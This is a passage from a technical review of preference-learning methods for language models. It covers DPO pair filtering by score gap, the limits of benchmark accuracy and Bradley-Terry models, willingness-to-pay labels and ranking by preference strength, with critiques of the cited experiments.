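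This supports the view that a larger gap usually means a clearer preference. It doesn't show that a gap of 2 means a preference twice as strong as a gap of 1, since sorting pairs into three groups depends only on the order of the gaps. The groups may also differ in other ways. Pairs with large gaps are less likely to have the wrong response marked as chosen, and their chosen responses may be better.

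Researchers usually discard close pairs, but Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, trains on them. It first applies DPO to pairs with larger gaps, starting with the largest. For pairs with a gap below 0.5, it then uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. Pang and colleagues switch because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so DPO can lower the probability of both when they are very similar.

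The results depend on the benchmark. Replacing ordinary DPO with MixDPO raised the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered its win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%. The Mistral model's win rate rose from 5.1% to 7.7% on AlpacaEval, and its win rate on Arena-Hard barely changed.

The results also depend heavily on the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 cut the Llama model's AlpacaEval result from 14.4% to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO. At a cut-off of 1.5, the result was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a gap below 1, so a modest change in the cut-off moves thousands of pairs from one loss to the other.

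Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, found much less sensitivity. They studied direct Nash optimization, which aims for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. Its practical version repeats DPO on fresh responses. The model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o scores these and its own answer from 0 to 6. Training then uses pairs whose scores differ by at least a set amount.

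The researchers varied that minimum from 1 to 5 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The win rates below are against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length.

| Minimum gap | Pairs selected | Average score of rejected responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

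The win rate changed by at most 2.4 points while the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82. Each setting had a single run, and Tsai and colleagues treat differences of a few points as suggestive at best. A separate version of their code gave a win rate of 43.9% with a minimum gap of 2, compared with 37.7% in the table, so implementation details may matter more than the gap.

The result could be flat because two effects cancel. A larger minimum gap leaves clearer pairs, which should help, but fewer of them, which should hurt. Pang and colleagues held the number of pairs at 5,000 in their first experiment and found that clearer pairs were better. Separating the effects here would require training on the same number of pairs at every setting. The sweep also has no run without a minimum gap, so it can't show whether filtering helps at all. According to Tsai and colleagues, the original study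 of the method found that filtering helped.

They also point out a weakness in the reason for filtering. In the theory behind direct Nash optimization, each pair has a target probability that depends on the difference between two true rewards, and ordinary DPO is a good substitute only when that target is close to 1. The method therefore keeps pairs with large score gaps, assuming that their reward gaps are large too. But GPT-4o's scores are ordinal, so a large score gap doesn't guarantee a large reward gap.

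### Why accuracy can miss distorted distances

RewardBench and RM-Bench test only whether the better response gets the higher reward, so a model can score perfectly even if the distances between its rewards are badly distorted. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 would earn the same accuracy as rewards of 2, 3 and 5, but in the opening example the optimal policy produced the best response 67% of the time with the first set and 84% with the second.

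Errors in preference strength have little effect on scores on these benchmarks, as an experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues shows. Even when they moved every label by one level, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original labels. This can turn a slight preference into a tie or "better" into "much better", but it can't reverse a preference. When the researchers instead replaced half of the labels with random ones, which often reverses preferences, accuracy fell to 75.7%. With every label random, it was 53.2%, close to chance.

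The researchers interpret the first result as evidence that learned thresholds absorb systematic bias. But the labels moved up or down with equal probability, so most of the errors cancel on average, whereas an annotator who says "much better" too readily makes errors in one direction. To test for this bias, they would have to consistently raise the strength of one annotator's labels, then check the reward gaps as well as the accuracy.

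Meta argued for Llama 2 that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model. But changing the loss usually also changes the distances between rewards, so a more accurate reward model may not produce a better chat model. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, a language model learned more slowly from rewards that were in perfect order but squeezed close together than from some rewards with many ordering errors.

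Calibration tests go a little further than accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* groups its nine rating levels into "bad", "normal" and "good" and compares the model's confidence in each group with how often it is right. The average mismatch was 26.7% for the starting Qwen model, 10.6% after ordinal training and 5.2% after the optional stage with quality labels. A model could be perfectly calibrated and still have the wrong distances between ratings, because a 90% probability that a response is "good" doesn't determine how much more a good response is worth than a normal one.

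## Would it be better to drop the magnitudes or measure them another way?

A developer who doubts the distances between judges' ratings can discard them and train only on which response won, or find another way to measure how much each difference matters.

### The case for keeping only the winner

A label that records only the winner stays the same under any monotone recoding of the ratings, so the same response wins whether a developer codes "much better" as 3 or 10. Such labels also remove differences in how judges use the scale. A judge who scores two responses 5 and 1 contributes one win for the first response, and so does a judge who scores them 4 and 2.

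The developer then doesn't need to estimate each judge's habits, which is hard with only a few ratings. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, program chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who wrote that the organisers "experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful".

The recorded winner can still be wrong if the two scores come from different judges or batches.

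Asking judges to compare items directly may also give a more accurate order than sorting their scores. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* points out that judges may make different kinds of error in the two tasks, so scores need not contain as much information as comparisons, even though they can be turned into an order. In experiments on a variety of tasks, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that scores were often much noisier than comparisons.

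Suppose two responses differ in quality by 1 point. If each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5, ranking the responses by score gives the right order 68% of the time. If a direct comparison has a single error with a standard deviation of 1, it gives the right order 84% of the time. Comparisons are also quicker, so a developer can collect more of them for the same money.

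Even so, scores from unknown scales can contain some useful information beyond their order. Wang and Shah study two items and two reviewers, with one item assigned to each reviewer at random. Each reviewer's scores rise with quality but are otherwise arbitrary. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the worse item 8 and the better one 9, while a strict reviewer would give them 2 and 4. The better item then scores higher than the worse one (9 to 2) if the lenient reviewer gets it, but lower (4 to 8) if the strict reviewer does.

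Always trusting the higher score is therefore right only half the time. But the gap is larger when the higher score is right (7 against 4), and Wang and Shah prove that something like this holds for any pair of increasing scales. They choose the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap. One of their formulas gives probabilities of 94% for a gap of 7 and 90% for a gap of 4, which makes the choice right 51.9% of the time here. No rule without randomness can guarantee being right more than half the time.

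The gain is small, and it is only in telling which item is better, not how much better. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowd work from their argument, because hurried workers' scores may not match their own rankings.

### Why the winners don't determine the best model

Whitfill and Slocum object that a developer can't work out which improvements to prioritise from winners alone. They prove that if labels record only the better response in each pair, no algorithm can pick the developer's favourite model from every limited set of models and for all possible developer preferences, however many labels it has.

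Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose Model 1 answers a medical question better than Model 2, but Model 2 writes a better email. The table shows how much two developers value each improvement.

| Developer | Better medical answer (Model 1) | Better email (Model 2) | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a health service | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Sells a writing tool | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

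The developers agree on which medical answer and which email is better, so they would produce identical labels. An algorithm given only those labels has to pick the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them no matter how many times the same pairs are labelled.

The argument assumes that the developer has to trade off performance on one prompt against performance on the other. If the developer could train a model that gave the better answer on both, the order of the responses would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training involves such trade-offs. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the average loss fell. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have generalised badly to those examples. The KL penalty is a more certain source of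 trade-offs, since moving further from the reference model on one prompt leaves less room to do so on others.

The theorem also covers the worst case only. It doesn't show how often an algorithm that counts wins picks the wrong model.

Graded labels would solve the two-prompt example, because the health service would call the medical answer "much better" and the email "slightly better", but they don't solve the general problem. Suppose two developers again give identical labels, with Model 1 much better on one prompt and Model 2 slightly better on three. A developer who values "much better" at 2 and "slightly better" at 1 should pick Model 2, while one who values them at 10 and 1 should pick Model 1.

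Another result in the paper is that, under standard assumptions about consistent preferences, a developer ranks models by their expected reward summed over prompts. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change that ranking, but the rewards for all prompts must be in the same unit. Labels that record only winners don't determine a common unit across prompts.

### Why Bradley-Terry doesn't close the gap

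The theorem assumes that a given pair always gets the same label. Real judges disagree, and a Bradley-Terry model uses how often they prefer one response to the other to estimate the distance between the two. But the distance can be the same for a typo as for dangerous medical advice if judges agree equally often about both, and most datasets contain only one judgment of each pair.

Whitfill and Slocum also make a less convincing argument against Bradley-Terry. When they asked people to put a value on improvements, the values had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. But Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the errors in judging one pair, not for the sizes of the improvements across different pairs.

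Differences between people also make average utilities harder to learn from comparisons. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that every user follows a Bradley-Terry model, but with personal utilities between 0 and 1. A user prefers response A to response B with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_A-u_B))$, where $\beta$ now measures how reliably users choose what they like. Many repeated comparisons by one user would reveal that user's utilities, but one comparison from each of many users doesn't reveal their average utilities.

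For example, let $\beta = 5$. Suppose 30% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while 70% value A at 0 and B at 0.2. The first group chooses A 99% of the time, and the second chooses B 73% of the time. B then wins 51% of comparisons, although A's average utility is 0.30 and B's is 0.14. This happens because the logistic function flattens out, so a preference five times as strong has much less than five times the effect on the win rate.

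Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can avoid such losses entirely. At $\beta = 5$, every method can get as little as 39% of the best achievable average utility for some population. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee, and its losses can grow exponentially with $\beta$ under a KL limit.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring the strength of a preference in money. Their labellers saw two responses, put the better one on top and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgments of responses from two public datasets. Whitfill and Slocum reported that naming an amount made each judgment take about 6–10% longer.

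The amounts in the paper's two examples look sensible. In one, a labeller gave a value of 6.34 to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures. In the other, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative, and that improvement got a value of 0.13.

If $w$ is the stated value of moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model minimises

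$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2.$$

Whitfill and Slocum use the same loss for DPO, with DPO's implicit rewards in place of $r$, and call the result cardinal DPO. They prove that the reward-model version finds the best model if the data cover every pair and every stated value is exactly right.

That last condition is hard to meet. No money changed hands, so labellers lost nothing by exaggerating, although Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments gave broadly similar answers. Exaggerating everything by the same factor would do no harm, but someone who states values of 1 and 4 for improvements worth 1 and 2 gives the second too much weight. The method also assumes that utility is linear in money (ten dollars is worth exactly twice as much as five), which is reasonable for small sums.

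Money also isn't a common unit in the final data, because some labellers instead used a unit in which a reference improvement was worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum then divided each labeller's values by that labeller's standard deviation. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, but also any real difference in how important each person's pairs were. No two labellers judged the same training pair, so the training data can't separate these two kinds of difference. Labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small separate set.

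### Does willingness to pay train better models?

In the most direct experiment, labellers judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. Cardinal DPO favoured a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO got 44 right and DPO got 16. (In some of these, the labeller liked both models equally, so both choices counted as right.)

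This is good evidence that the stated values help with trade-offs, and that counting wins usually works. But people who have just put a high value on one improvement may choose the matching model to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which could inflate the difference.

They next treated a reward model's scores as the true rewards and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Cardinal DPO, which used the exact reward differences, or with DPO, which used only the winners. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Exact differences are valuable if a developer has them, but people's stated values are not exact, and the two methods' results were much closer with real labels.

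| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, when the difference is mainly substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, when the difference is mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

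Cardinal DPO did better on important differences and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both methods were close to guessing overall, and the results changed greatly with $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred response in 65% of cases and DPO favoured it in 50%. At $\beta = 0.25$, both favoured it in 34%, well below chance. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods scored within half a point of each other.

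Whitfill and Slocum also report that cardinal DPO's squared error in predicting new stated values was 56% lower than DPO's. They take this as a sign that Bradley-Terry misses the strength of preferences. But they trained only cardinal DPO to predict these values, and a method can reduce squared error just by making smaller predictions.

Suppose the responses are in random order, so the stated values average zero, and the values have a standard deviation of 1. If DPO's predictions have the same spread but no relation to the values, its mean squared error is 2. Predicting zero for every pair gives an error of 1, which is 50% lower. Both methods are near 51% on held-out pairs, so it is hard to rule out that the lower error comes from predictions closer to zero. Comparing the methods' errors with the error of constant predictions would settle this.

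These experiments compared willingness to pay with binary labels, not with ratings, and the loss changed along with the data. The paper's argument against Likert scales is that a score of 1 out of 5 isn't "5 times less good" than a 5. But the loss uses differences, not ratios, so an interval scale is enough. Ratings would fail here only if their steps were unequal, and stated amounts of money could have the same problem. A fair test would collect "slightly better", "better" and "much better" labels for the same pairs and train on them with the same squared-error loss.

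### Ranking strengths instead of measuring them

*ResponseRank*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, uses the order of preference strengths but not their magnitudes. Its signals of strength include agreement among annotators and response time, on the theory that people decide faster when they have a clear preference.

Raw response times have the same problem as raw ratings. Suppose a quick annotator takes 2 seconds over a clear choice and 4 over a close one, while a slow annotator takes 10 and 20. On a single scale, the quick annotator's close choice (4 seconds) would look clearer than the slow annotator's clear one (10 seconds). The method therefore ranks comparisons only within groups where the signal should mean the same thing, such as one annotator's judgments.

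Let $s_1,\dots,s_k$ be the reward leads of the chosen responses in one group, listed from the strongest preference to the weakest. Training maximises the probability of that ranking,

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{s_i}}.$$

The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero at the bottom of every ranking, which pushes all the real leads above zero. With leads of 2 and 1, the probability is 49% if the signal ranks the larger lead first and 22% if it ranks the smaller lead first. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

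Any relabelling of the signal that keeps the order within each group leaves this loss unchanged. The order of preference strengths contains more information than the order of responses. If a judge considers the step from A to B as large as the step from B to C, then B lies halfway between A and C. With enough responses to compare, such judgments can divide the scale more and more finely. The paper cites a 1955 proof that, under suitable assumptions, the order of differences determines utilities up to a linear rescaling. With limited data, the exponential formula still affects the spacing.

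The researchers propose the Pearson distance correlation to measure whether a model has learned distances. It is the correlation between the true and predicted absolute differences in utility over random pairs of items. If the true values are 2, 3 and 5, the gaps between the three pairs are 1, 2 and 3. Predictions of 20, 30 and 50 score 1, while predictions of 2, 3 and 4 score 0.87, although both get every pair in the right order. Predictions of −2, −3 and −5 also score 1 despite getting every pair backwards, so the measure has to be used alongside accuracy.

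The measure needs the true utilities, which are unknown for real responses. The paper suggests estimating them with a Bradley-Terry model trained on a much larger dataset. The measure would then reward agreement with that model's distances, including any that are wrong.

### What the rankings add

The researchers simulated 100 small datasets with known true utilities, in which larger utility differences led to faster responses, and compared their method with a regression that predicts utility differences from response times. The regression used the correct formula but ignored differences in annotators' speed.

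| Method | Distance correlation, same speeds | Distance correlation, different speeds | Accuracy, same speeds | Accuracy, different speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.50 | 0.53 | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| Regression on response times | 0.69 | 0.24 | 81.8% | 64.8% |
| Local rankings | 0.66 | 0.68 | 80.7% | 80.8% |

Regression was slightly better than rankings when everyone shared one time scale. When time scales differed between people, regression was far worse than ignoring the times altogether, but rankings avoided this problem because they use only the order. The simulated differences in speed were extreme, so the problem would probably be smaller in real data.

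The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, which has four annotations of each pair. They used one annotation as the label, repeated each experiment 30 times and tested the models on RewardBench 2.

| Strength signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
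| Random rankings | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |

Agreement helped, but stated strength gave no statistically significant gain. With only two strength labels, a third of comparisons could not be paired with one that had a different label for ranking. Response time did no better than random rankings, perhaps because the recorded time included writing justifications and answering other questions. Response time was also more closely related to text length than to agreement.

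Random rankings scored 4.9 points below Bradley-Terry, a bigger loss than the 3.0 points gained from agreement. A developer therefore needs some evidence that a signal reflects strength before ranking by it.

Measuring agreement also requires more annotations. The method matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four annotations instead of one, so it used about 2.8 times as many in total. The extra annotations don't fully explain the gain, though, because using agreement as a target probability in the Bradley-Terry loss raised the score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. This suggests that the order of a strength signal can be more useful than its numerical value, although the researchers tried only two ways of turning the annotations into probabilities.

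The paper doesn't test whether these reward models produce better language models. In simulated control tasks, policies trained with the method often did better than those trained with Bradley-Terry, but with five runs per setting, many of the differences were within the margin of error.

Agreement and response time don't solve Whitfill and Slocum's problem, because they measure how clear a preference is, not how much it matters. A developer could instead ask judges which of two improvements matters more and rank the answers in the same way, without using money or numbers.

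People may not have a stable answer to that question either. Ghafouri and colleagues describe research in which people choose one option over another but give the second a higher numerical rating. They argue that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them. Repeating some of the questions later, in different words, would show how stable the answers are.
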